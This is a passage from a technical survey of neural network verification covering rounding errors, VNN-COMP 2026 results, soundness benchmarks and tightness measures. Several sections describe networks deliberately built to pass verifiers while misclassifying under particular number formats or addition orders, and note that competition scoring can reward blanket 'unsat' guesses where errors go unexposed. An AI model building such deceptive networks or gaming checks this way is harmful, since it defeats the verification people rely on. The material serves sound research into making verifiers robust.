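The altered networks add a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect at the output, as in the example with 50,000,004. Test accuracy on digits fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. On the worst of the three networks, 7.9% of all certificates were found to be false, and the search may have missed others.

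Exact certificates seem reliable in 32-bit arithmetic for naturally trained networks at ordinary distances. The risk that a certificate fails is much greater when the network comes from someone with a reason to deceive the verifier.

### When the deployment decides the answer

Szász and colleagues built networks that classify inputs correctly or incorrectly depending on where they run. They inserted small sums whose results vary with the number format or the order of addition, and used those results to control the classification. The table gives one network's accuracy on handwritten digits in two software libraries, PyTorch and Flux.

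| Images processed at once | PyTorch, processor | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, processor | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

The weights are the same in all eight cases. On a GPU with PyTorch, an almost useless classifier became a good one when it processed ten images at once instead of one. Another pair of networks had 98.11% accuracy in one number format (32-bit or 64-bit) and 0.11% in the other.

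Szász and colleagues then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly, DeepZ and β-CROWN, on the first 100 test images. A configuration passed a test only if it certified none of the images.

| What triggers the bad behaviour | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| a different number format | 0 of 10 |
| order of addition, easy to detect | 10 of 10 |
| order of addition, harder to detect | 4 of 10 |
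| order of addition, hardest to detect | 0 of 10 |

None of the eight deployment settings triggered the hardest case, so it is partly hypothetical. But changing the number format is common in practice, and it triggered the bad behaviour as designed.

Such differences arise because a GPU divides a long sum among many small processors and combines the partial results. The division can depend on the hardware, the library and the number of images, and sometimes varies between runs. *TAO* (2025) also lists merging several operations into one as a source of variation. A rounding-aware proof for one implementation may therefore no longer hold after a library update or a hardware change, even if the weights stay the same. Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover.

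Developers can instead fix the order of every operation, so that the verifier has only one calculation to consider. According to *TAO*, systems that eliminate the variation are slower and take more engineering effort.

### Outward rounding and exact fractions

With outward rounding, a verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. For (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000, the addition gives limits of 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, and the subtraction gives 0 and 8. This range contains both the exact answer, 1, and the rounded answer, 0.

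But if the verifier subtracts first, every step is exact and both limits are 1. These limits are correct for the exact network but wrong for a network that adds first and gets 0. Szász and colleagues proved that outward rounding always covers the exact result, and that it covers the deployed result if the verifier uses the network's number format, rounding rules and fixed order of operations. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find one that produces the extreme result. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always work, and the researchers suspect that finding the right order is NP-hard.

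Outward rounding can also be slow. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot explain that PyTorch programs can't control the direction of rounding, so the verifier PyRAT guarantees outward rounding only on CPUs. In a small test of nine problems with a five-minute limit, PyRAT solved one problem on a CPU and answered three on a GPU, but two of the GPU answers were wrong. Their own solver, JET, which rounds outward on GPUs too, gave no wrong answers but timed out on seven of the nine problems.

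Exact fractions remove rounding from the verifier or checker but not from the network, as Murray's counterexamples show. Jia and Rinard add that a verifier would also need exact arithmetic in its preparatory calculations, such as those for the limits on hidden neurons, and that the speed of exact solvers on such large problems is untested.

Jia and Rinard argue against handling rounding error by proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for ε = 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the error is smaller than the difference between the two values.

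### Adding an error term at each layer

Murray's method calculates how large the reserve must be. Let D(k) be an upper limit on the distance between the computed and exact values after layer k, for every allowed input. The inputs are exact, so D(0) = 0, and each layer gives

D(k) = α(k)·D(k−1) + β(k).

Here α(k) is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify earlier errors, and β(k) covers the new rounding errors the layer adds. These new errors grow with the number of terms in each sum and the size of the values, which is why adding a huge constant and subtracting it later causes such large errors. The certifier also checks that no value can exceed the largest number the format can hold.

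It certifies an input if, for every competing class,

computed lead − L·ε − (E1 + E2) > 0.

E1 covers rounding at the original input, where we observe the lead, and E2 covers rounding at any other input within distance ε. In the running example, similar reasoning gave a limit of 2.0000004. With the constant 50,000,004, each of the first two additions in the last layer can be off by 2, so the limit rises to just over 6, which is too high to prove either property.

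The first version of the paper, from March 2026, gives the cost on 10,000 test images per dataset.

| Images | Certified for the exact network | Certified for the 32-bit network | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 0.78 ms |
| clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 1.00 ms |
| colour photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 1.38 ms |

The loss is small for digits and clothing but removes more than half of the certificates for colour photographs. Each photograph has 3,072 input numbers, compared with 784 for the other images, so errors accumulate over longer sums. (The times exclude some calculations on the weights, which the certifier does once per network.)

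Before deployment, a developer can recover some of the loss by running the network in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference at the original input. This tightens E1 but not E2, which must cover inputs that nobody has run. With this measurement, 25.57% of the colour photographs were both correctly classified and certified, compared with 35.95% for the exact network. A later version of the paper reports that the measurement recovers most of the loss on these images.

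In 16-bit arithmetic, the error terms were so large that the method certified no test images. This is a serious limitation because developers often use shorter formats to save memory and time.

Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a system for computer-checked proofs, but the Python program that applies it has no such proof. The theory covers fully connected networks that use standard rounding and activation functions, such as ReLU, that add no rounding error. It doesn't cover merged operations or special hardware that depart from the standard rules.

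### Changing the network or verifying its code

Developers can also avoid the problem by quantising the network, which restricts its weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. Jia and Rinard explain that if the steps are large enough compared with the possible rounding error, rounding to the nearest permitted value removes the error. The verifier can then analyse the same values that the network computes. However, researchers know less about how to train and verify robust quantised networks.

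Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding and mathematical functions. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and left the rest undecided. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

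### Mismatches from exporting a model

Even perfect arithmetic doesn't help if exporting the network changes it. Some tools that convert PyTorch models to ONNX, a common exchange format, run the model once and record the operations it performs. George and colleagues warn that this can miss parts of the program that run only under certain conditions.

Suppose the program for the running example doubles its output when x2 is greater than 0.9. If the developer exports it by recording the operations it performs on the input (0.5, −0.25), the exported network won't include the doubling. A verifier can correctly prove y ≤ 2 for this network, but the original program outputs 4 at (1, 1). Comparing the two on a few random inputs might not reveal the difference, because only one input in twenty triggers the doubling.

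Mismatches can also come from different versions of ONNX's operations, a change of number format, or a model left in training mode, in which some layers behave differently. In a language model, the exported attention mask, which controls which words can influence each other, may be wrong. The inputs and outputs often still have the right dimensions despite such errors, so the software runs without reporting a problem. Even an accurate ONNX file doesn't specify the order of additions, so it doesn't fully determine the rounded output.

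### The 2026 competition rule

Rounding also complicates how the annual competition checks counterexamples. Earlier editions allowed counterexamples to violate the input and output conditions slightly. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem. In the running example, y ≤ 2 is true, but an input tolerance of 0.0001 would allow x1 = 1.0001, which would give y = 2.0002. One tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the relaxed one.

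This is why the 2026 rules allow no tolerance on inputs. They keep the output tolerance of 0.0001 for awarding points, but not for penalising "unsat" answers.

Two tools can therefore still earn full points for contradictory answers. For example, the property y < 2.00005 is true, so a tool that proves it gets credit. A tool that submits (1, 0) as a counterexample also gets credit, because the output of 2 is within 0.0001 of a violation. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because it stops tolerances from enlarging the input set but doesn't penalise tools for small numerical differences. The organisers' own run of the network is also rounded, so another implementation might classify a borderline counterexample differently.

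## How often are verifiers wrong, and how are they tested?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often verifiers report false properties as proved. In VNN-COMP 2026, other tools found counterexamples to at most about 1.3% of "proved" answers, but some errors may have gone unnoticed because counterexamples can be hard to find. Researchers therefore build test problems with known answers, or check a verifier's intermediate bounds directly.

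### Competing without an answer key

One benchmark in the 2026 competition contains 200 robustness properties for two small vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on attention. Its designers removed every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample. The verifier ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, taking about a second for each, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. ACT received full marks because no tool submitted a valid counterexample, and a program that reported every property as proved without reading the network would have received the same score.

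ACT's answers may be right, but they are surprising because ACT proved 35 properties on a benchmark of larger image classifiers, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. The transformer benchmark's designers removed nearly all the problems with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers.

The scoring rules discourage guessing, but only where a wrong answer is likely to be exposed. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one costs 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. If q is the chance that a guess of "unsat" is exposed as wrong, its expected score is

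10·(1 − q) − 150·q = 10 − 160·q.

This is positive whenever q is below 1 in 16. On the transformer benchmark, q was zero.

### SoundnessBench: hiding a counterexample

SoundnessBench, by Zhou and colleagues, tests verifiers with counterexamples that common attacks miss. An obvious counterexample is a poor test of a verifier's proofs because most tools run an attack and, if it succeeds, report the counterexample without trying to prove the false property.

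To build one, the researchers choose an input and plant a counterexample at a nearby point. They then train the network towards two goals:

1. At the planted point, the network should give the wrong class.
2. At other points near the input, it should give the right class. During training, an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for violations, and the training corrects the ones it finds.

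PGD repeatedly moves the input in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, and returns it to the allowed set whenever it leaves. After training, the slopes around the planted point should no longer lead PGD towards it. The training also reuses input changes that PGD found in recent rounds, so that the network doesn't learn to resist only the latest ones. A stronger attack can replace PGD without a redesign of the rest of the method.

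The original study found bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two shared the average-pooling error described earlier.

The competition uses its own version of the benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which every problem had a counterexample, so any "unsat" answer pointed to a bug. The 2026 version mixes true and false properties. Of its 60 problems, tools proved 14, refuted 45 and left one undecided.

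| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Counted as incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple's plain PGD attack found none of the counterexamples, but the two leading tools found most of them, so the benchmark is now a weaker test of the best tools' proofs. Zhou and colleagues anticipated this, and recommend retraining the networks against stronger attacks once verifiers start finding the hidden counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed this benchmark, so its result isn't independent.

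The 2026 version also covers few kinds of layer. It includes fully connected and convolutional layers, ReLUs and skip connections, but not average pooling, so it could not have revealed the error that the original study found in auto_LiRPA.

### SAT ReLU: borrowing answers from logic

Edoardo Manino designed another benchmark, SAT ReLU, by turning 100 logical formulas into networks. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables. Fifty of them can be made true by some assignment of true and false to their variables, and the other 50 can't. Each network's property has a counterexample exactly when the formula can be made true, so the correct answer is known in advance.

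The construction resembles the one Katz and colleagues used to show that verification is NP-complete, but it has to handle inputs between 0 and 1. The clauses "p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q" and "not p or not q" can't all be true, because every assignment of true or false to p and q breaks exactly one of them. But if the network represents "p or q" by 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q), and the others in the same way, all four expressions equal 1 at p = q = ½, as if every clause were true.

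The network therefore has a second output that is positive if any input is neither 0 nor 1. One way to compute it is to add up

ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1)

for every variable p. This is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, and positive in between. A counterexample must bring the first output to at least 1 while keeping the second at or below 0.

In 2026 α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 problems correctly. SuperSimple had 14 incorrect results and CORA had one, all on satisfiable formulas. These may have been false proofs or counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. The networks have only one hidden layer, so even a perfect score is only weak evidence that a verifier is correct on deep networks or other kinds of layer.

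### Comparing neuron values with their bounds

Tests with known answers reveal a verifier error only if it changes the final answer. ACT includes a more direct test, based on work by Liu and Sui, that runs the network on sampled inputs and checks whether each neuron's value lies within the bounds the verifier computed.

Suppose a programmer computes interval bounds for the running example but forgets the absolute values in the radius formula. The radius of z2 = x1 − x2 then comes out as 1 − 1 = 0 instead of 2. At the input (1, −1), the comparison looks like this:

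| Value | Actual | Computed bounds | Within bounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 0 | −2 to 2 | yes |
| z2 | 2 | 0 to 0 | no |
| a1 | 0 | 0 to 2 | yes |
| a2 | 2 | 0 to 0 | no |
| y | 2 | 0 to 2 | yes |

The computed range of y is exactly right, so no test of the output could reveal the bug. Checking the hidden values reveals it and shows where it is. The inputs satisfy their bounds but z2 doesn't, so the step that computes z2 must be wrong. The bounds on a2 are also wrong, but the ReLU rule correctly derived them from the wrong bounds on z2. In general, if a real run satisfies the constraint before a step but violates the one after it, that step is unsound.

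The method needs access to the verifier's internal bounds, and it must compare each bound only with inputs to which that bound applies. The samples can also miss a rare violation.

### The error counts for 2026

Ladner and colleagues list eight of the 13 tools as having incorrect results in the main track. The list combines three kinds of failure:

- The tool answered "unsat", but another tool submitted a valid counterexample.
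- The tool answered "sat", but its counterexample failed the check.
- The tool answered "sat" without submitting a counterexample.

Only the first is a false proof. The published totals don't separate the three, but the results for individual benchmarks give some clues.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred | What we can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on SafeNLP, 294 on 16 other benchmarks | mostly or entirely invalid counterexamples |
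| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on SafeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench | unclear |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on SafeNLP, 4 on three other benchmarks | unclear |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | unclear |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu | the 3 on ACAS Xu were false claims of a violation; the rest are unclear |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation | probably false "unsat" answers |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | unclear |
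| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | almost certainly an invalid counterexample |

Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares them for submission, and has since fixed it. The organisers credited Agate with no counterexamples, which fits this explanation. SafeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, has a large effect on the totals because it has 1,080 problems, almost a third of the main track.

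ACT's three incorrect results on ACAS Xu were for properties that other tools proved, so ACT must have claimed violations it couldn't demonstrate. α,β-CROWN's incorrect result was on the one SoundnessBench problem that no tool solved. The organisers could have penalised an "unsat" answer there only if another tool had given a valid counterexample, and none did.

These inferences give a rough upper limit on the false proofs that the competition exposed. Without Agate's results, ACT's three and the one for α,β-CROWN, 176 incorrect results remain. The organisers credited the tools with 13,202 "unsat" answers, so even if all 176 were false proofs, they would make up only about 1.3% of all "unsat" answers. The limit doesn't cover false proofs that nobody exposed, such as any among ACT's answers on the transformer benchmark.

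The errors also affected the ranking. NeuralSAT finished fourth, about 88 points behind PyRAT, after penalties reduced its scores on SafeNLP and SoundnessBench to zero. Without the penalties, it would have scored about 140 points more and finished third.

NeuralSAT came second in 2025 under the same point system. The reports for both years list the same version of its code. If that is accurate, the stricter check of counterexamples in 2026 may be a better explanation for some of its errors than a new bug.

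### SobolBox: usually right but unsound

SobolBox shows that a tool can give many correct "unsat" answers without proving any of them. It bases its answers on sampling and optimisation, which can miss the network's highest and lowest outputs.

The organisers credited SobolBox with 204 "unsat" answers in 2026. Of these, 195 were on four benchmarks where other tools solved every problem, and all 195 matched the answers from tools that compute bounds. On ACAS Xu alone, SobolBox correctly answered "unsat" for 115 of the 139 true properties.

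SobolBox's two incorrect results were on a benchmark of image-generating networks, and both concerned properties that other tools refuted. The errors were more likely false "unsat" answers than false counterexamples, because SobolBox finds its counterexamples by running the network. Its method is unsound, but it would have had no incorrect results if it had skipped that benchmark.

### Vibecheck's clean record

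Vibecheck, the runner-up, had 3,108 credited answers and no incorrect results. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak developed it with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. They are also on the team behind nnenum, an older tool that had 58 incorrect results.

This is good evidence that Vibecheck has no common, easily triggered bug. It handled many kinds of network, and its correct answers on SAT ReLU didn't depend on what other tools found. But there were fewer difficult tests of its proofs than the totals suggest. A false property tests them only if Vibecheck misses a counterexample that another tool finds. Comparing its results with those of α,β-CROWN gives at least 22 such properties: 14 about traffic signs, 6 in SoundnessBench and 2 about malware. Vibecheck declared none of them proved, but 22 properties are too few to rule out an occasional error. If Vibecheck wrongly "proved" one in 20 such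 properties, it would have about a one-in-three chance of making no mistakes on all 22.

Developers can also run their tools on the public benchmarks before entering the competition. They should, but this makes the competition less likely to reveal errors than a test on new networks would be.

PyRAT had no incorrect results in the competition either. But in the small test by Tsao and Talbot described earlier, two of its three answers on a GPU were wrong. That test used different problems, so a bug or rounding error that never affected the competition results could still affect the answers there.

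The organisers plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth where they exist, and suggest more rigorous soundness tests for future competitions. Such tests can find more bugs, but they can't confirm a particular "unsat" answer on a new network, which requires a certificate and an independent checker.

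## How is the tightness of a certificate measured?

Tightness is how close a proved bound is to the true extreme value. For an upper bound, the most direct measure is

gap = proved upper bound − exact maximum.

A bound proves a true property y ≤ c only if its gap is no larger than the slack, which is c minus the exact maximum. In the running example, the slack is 1.5 for y ≤ 3.5 and 0.5 for y ≤ 2.5.

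| Method | Proved bound | Gap | y ≤ 3.5 | y ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| interval bounds | y ≤ 4 | 2 | open | open |
| linear bounds | y ≤ 3 | 1 | proved | open |
| joint constraint on z1 and z2 | y ≤ 2 | 0 | proved | proved |

Improving the bound from 3 to 2.6 would shrink the gap by 40% without proving anything new. The gap also depends on units, since multiplying the output by 1,000 multiplies the gap by 1,000 too. Dividing the gap by the exact maximum removes the units but gives misleadingly large values when the maximum is near zero. If the network subtracted 1.99 from its output, the maximum would be 0.01 and the same gap of 1 would be a relative error of 10,000%. Dividing the gap by the slack is more informative, because the proof succeeds exactly when that ratio is at most 1.

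The gap's main drawback is that it requires the exact maximum, which only a complete solver can compute, and usually only for small networks. Some researchers therefore use a tighter relaxation as the reference. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses another semidefinite relaxation, LayerSDP. A gap of zero then means only that the two relaxations give the same bound. In the running example, optimised linear bounds and linear programming both give y ≤ 3, which is 1 above the exact maximum.

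### The bracket between a proof and an attack

An attack gives a value that the network really reaches, so

best value found by attack ≤ exact maximum ≤ proved bound.

The width of this bracket is the gap plus the amount by which the attack falls short. Suppose the best input an attack finds in the running example is (0.5, −0.25), where y = 1. With linear bounds, the bracket runs from 1 to 3, and half of its width comes from the attack's shortfall. A better attack would narrow the bracket even if the proof stayed the same.

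The share of test images proved robust is at most the share that are truly robust, which is at most the share that survive an attack. The undecided share consists of the images that survive the attack but are not proved robust.

The bracket is also a consistency check, because no attack can succeed on an image with a valid proof of robustness. For one digit classifier, *SDP-CROWN* reports that 54% of images survived an attack and that a slow semidefinite method, BM-Full, proved 53% robust. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reuses this network with the same radius and settings, but reports that only 50.5% of images survived an attack. If the images were also the same, the 53% and 50.5% figures cannot both be right.

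### Certified and attacked radius

For robustness, we can instead compare two distances:

radius ratio = largest radius proved safe ÷ smallest radius at which an attack succeeds.

The ratio is at most 1, and a higher ratio means a tighter certificate. Suppose the inputs of the running example range from −ε to ε, and we want to prove that y ≤ 2.5. The true maximum of y is 2ε, so the property holds up to ε = 1.25. Linear bounds give an upper bound of 3ε, which proves the property up to ε = 0.83. Interval bounds give 4ε, which proves it up to ε = 0.625. With a perfect attack, the ratio is 0.67 for linear bounds and 0.5 for interval bounds.

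This measure doesn't depend on the units of the output, but it requires many runs of both the verifier and the attack. It can also mislead when researchers average margins across problems before finding the radius. *SDP-CROWN* reports the radius at which the average proved margin over 90 problems (ten images with nine wrong classes each) falls to zero. That average can be positive even when some problems have no proof, as with margins of 5 and −1. Averaging over classes also overstates the radius for an image, because the image needs a proof against all nine wrong classes.

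### A profile of the layers

A verifier's final bound doesn't show where it lost precision. For that, we can compute a ratio for each neuron and take the average or the maximum over each layer:

width ratio = (proved upper limit − proved lower limit) ÷ (largest sampled value − smallest sampled value).

The table shows the ratios for the running example if the samples include the true extremes.

| Value | True range | Interval bounds | Zonotopes | Linear bounds, best slopes |
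|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1, z2 | −2 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a1, a2 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| y | 0 to 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

Zonotopes first lose precision at the ReLUs. For interval bounds, the ratio rises only at the final addition, although the cause is the box for a1 and a2. If we measure only single neurons, we can't see this kind of loss until a later layer combines them. To find it earlier, we can also measure a few sums and differences, such as a1 + a2.

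Another way to locate the loss is to replace the constraint at one layer with a tighter one and recompute the final bound. Adding a1 + a2 ≤ 2 to the interval bounds lowers the limit on y from 4 to 2, so the original bound was loose because it left out this constraint. If the tighter constraint comes from samples, the new bound can help locate the loss but is not proven to hold.

A sampled range is never wider than the true range, because every sample is a value the network really produces. It falls further short when fewer inputs give values near the extremes. With 100 random inputs to the running example, the largest y is about 1.96 on average, since y is close to 2 along a whole edge of the square. The largest z1 is only about 1.75 on average, since z1 is close to 2 only near one corner. Compared with the sampled range, the exact bounds on z1 would appear 14% too wide.

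The sampling error can be far worse in high dimensions. Consider a neuron that adds 784 inputs, each between −1 and 1. Its true range is −784 to 784, but its values on a million random samples would almost certainly all fall between −100 and 100, so an exact bound would look at least 7.8 times too wide. In this case, searching along the neuron's gradient would immediately find both extremes, so a profile should include a description of how the samples were chosen. The ratio is also undefined for a neuron that has the same value in every sample, such as a ReLU that always outputs zero.

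### Counting unstable neurons

A neuron is unstable if l < 0 < u. The number of unstable neurons in a layer indicates how many ReLUs the verifier has to relax or split. The verifier already has l and u, so the count takes no extra computation.

The number of unstable neurons is a crude measure of tightness. The running example has two unstable neurons whether the final bound is 4, 3 or 2. The count treats a neuron with limits −0.001 and 2 the same as one with limits −2 and 2, although the area of the triangle, |l|·u/2, is 0.001 for the first and 2 for the second. It also includes neurons that only appear unstable because their limits are loose. If a neuron takes both signs across sampled inputs, it is truly unstable, and tighter bounds can't change that. Tighter bounds might stabilise the rest.

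### Two sources of loss

Chiu and colleagues divide the loss at a layer into two parts. Geometric loss arises when the verifier allows pre-activations that no input produces. Functional loss arises when the verifier's linear bound on the ReLUs is looser than necessary over the pre-activations it allows.

In the running example, linear bounds suffer only from the first. They treat z1 and z2 as if they could take any values in the box from −2 to 2, which gives

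a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2.

Over that box the inequality is as tight as possible, because both sides reach 4 at z1 = z2 = 2. But the network only produces pairs with |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the constant for those pairs falls from 2 to 1:

a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1 ≤ 2.

The slopes are the same, so the whole gap of 1 is geometric. For other networks and input sets, a verifier may also have to change the slopes to benefit from the smaller set.

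### Propagation tightness

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, defined a measure specifically for interval bounds. Propagation tightness, τ, compares the smallest possible box around the outputs with the box from layer-by-layer intervals:

τ = width of the smallest box ÷ width of the interval bounds.

The tightness τ is the width of the smallest box containing the outputs divided by the width of the interval bounds. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the interval bounds are exact. For a network of L linear layers without ReLUs, the smallest box has radius |W_L···W_1|·ε, and the interval bounds have radius |W_L|···|W_1|·ε. The first formula multiplies the weights before taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel. Without its ReLUs, the running example computes y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1. For inputs between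 −1 and 1, the two radii are 2 and 4, so τ = ½.

Mao and colleagues proved that interval bounds are exact for every input box of a two-layer linear network only if no cancellation occurs, meaning that for each input and output, the nonzero products of weights along the paths between them all have the same sign. The running example fails this condition because x2 reaches y with weight +1 through z1 and −1 through z2. The condition is very restrictive because, with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, only 19 of the 100 signs in the combined weight matrix can be chosen freely.

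The exact box is hard to compute for a ReLU network, so tightness is measured locally. The local measure keeps only the ReLUs that are active at one input and compares how fast the exact and layer-by-layer boxes grow as the input box expands from that input. In the running example, both ReLUs are active at (0.5, −0.25), and τ = ½. At (0, 0.5) only the first is active, so nothing cancels and τ = 1. At (−0.5, 0) neither is active, and τ is undefined.

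The local value is approximate for larger boxes because ReLUs can switch state within them. On small digit classifiers, its average error relative to an exact solver was below 0.5% for pixel changes up to 0.05, and 2.2% at 0.1.

Their theoretical results, which they have also formalised in Lean, mostly concern linear networks:

- **Width.** In a two-layer network with random weights and d hidden neurons, the ratio of the expected widths is about √(π/(2d)). For d = 500 this is 0.056, so interval bounds are about 18 times too wide.
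- **Depth.** The ratio falls at least exponentially with depth. For ten layers of 500 neurons, it is at most 0.056⁵, or less than one in a million.
- **Training.** Under certain conditions on the weights, training on interval bounds pushes τ upwards compared with ordinary training.
- **Bottlenecks.** Suppose a network compresses high-dimensional data to k numbers and reconstructs it. Even if it reconstructs every data point perfectly, the smallest output box grows roughly with √k and the interval bounds with k. For k = 100, the factors are about 8 and 64.

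The table gives their measurements for a four-layer classifier of small colour photographs. They certified the images with a stronger verifier, MN-BaB, so the certified share isn't limited by interval bounds. (The accuracy figures for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.)

| Training method | τ, ε = 2/255 | Accuracy | Certified | τ, ε = 8/255 | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
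| PGD (attacks only) | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT (no interval bounds) | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R (weak use of interval bounds) | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR (interval bounds on small regions) | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP (interval bounds on the full region) | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

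Accuracy falls as τ rises. For the smaller pixel change, the network with the most certified images has a τ of only 0.033, and the one with the highest τ has the fewest. A high τ means that a method that needs little computation gives nearly exact bounds on a network, but the network may be less accurate as a result.

Widening the networks raised the certified share in 10 of 11 comparisons, though usually by about a percentage point or less. Adding layers increased the share of training images that interval bounds could certify, but only up to seven layers.

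### What interval bounds can't prove

Training can't remove every weakness of interval bounds. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows this with three points on a line. The network should give a negative output at −2 and 2 and a positive output at 0. Each sign must hold at every distance below 1 from its point, which makes the regions around the points as large as possible without overlapping.

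A ReLU network can compute the function 1 − |x| as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The function is positive for x between −1 and 1, so its true radius around 0 is 1. For x between −r and r, interval bounds allow both ReLUs to equal r at once, which gives a lower limit of 1 − 2r. They can therefore prove a positive output only for r below 0.5, half the true radius. Linear bounds give a lower limit of 1 − r, which is exact.

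Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network of any shape lets interval bounds prove all the required regions. The argument goes as follows:

1. The output must be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right. It must therefore be 0 at −1, because the network is continuous. By the same argument, it is 0 at 1.
2. Whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points on a line, interval bounds for some box strictly between them include that output.
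3. Some box strictly between −1 and 1 therefore has interval bounds that include 0, so they can't prove that its outputs are positive.

This restriction is less severe in practice than it sounds, because it applies only when regions almost touch. Baader and others had already shown that ReLU networks with nearly exact interval bounds can approximate any continuous function, so for any fixed radius below 1, interval bounds work for some network.

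With one hidden layer, the limit is much stronger. If ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points are spaced 2 apart with alternating signs, interval bounds can't prove a radius of α around all of them for any such network, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For α = 0.5, the limit applies to nine or more points. A robust network with one hidden layer always exists for these points, but interval bounds can't prove its robustness.

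### Recent measurements

Chiu and colleagues measured how much linear and semidefinite methods leave undecided when the Euclidean size of an image change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) is limited. The allowed images form a ball, and the corners of a box around it are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, where n is the number of inputs. For a colour photograph with 3,072 inputs, that factor is about 55, which makes the bounds much looser in methods that bound each neuron separately.

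SDP-CROWN reduces this loss by adding ellipsoids whose axes line up with individual neurons. The new method also keeps the exact image of the previous layer's ellipsoid under the weights, and it optimises the slopes freely. The table gives the share of images that each method proved robust on the five networks that were not specially trained to limit how fast their outputs change.

| Network | Survived attack | α-CROWN | β-CROWN, with splitting | SDP-CROWN | New method | New method, with splitting |
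|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits, CNN-small NOR | 98% | 3% | 29.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
| digits, CNN-small ADV | 98.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| photographs, CNN-small NOR | 75.5% | 5% | 24% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| photographs, CNN-A-Adv | 63.5% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |
| photographs, CNN-A-Adv4 | 53% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

The undecided share for CNN-A-Adv fell from 63% with α-CROWN to 14.5% with the new method and splitting. Average time per image rose from 2.5 to 49 seconds, but β-CROWN took 122 seconds and proved far less. These results provide little evidence about changes limited separately for each pixel, to which linear bounds are much better suited.

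Zhang, Papalia and colleagues tested the doubly non-negative relaxation on networks with only two inputs and small hidden layers. These could be solved exactly, so they could measure the true gap between each bound and the exact value. Across 100 random networks of each size, the standard semidefinite relaxation became looser as the networks grew wider or deeper, while the doubly non-negative one did not. Their faster search found the doubly non-negative relaxation's best bound in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on network size.

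### Comparing verifiers fairly

Most comparisons count results instead of measuring gaps:

share proved = properties proved within the time limit ÷ properties not refuted.

Upper bounds of 4, 3 and 2 on y prove 0%, 50% and 100% of the two properties y ≤ 3.5 and y ≤ 2.5. If the benchmark contained y ≤ 5 and y ≤ 6 instead, all three bounds would prove 100%. The share of properties proved measures what users want, but it depends on the choice of properties as well as on the verifier.

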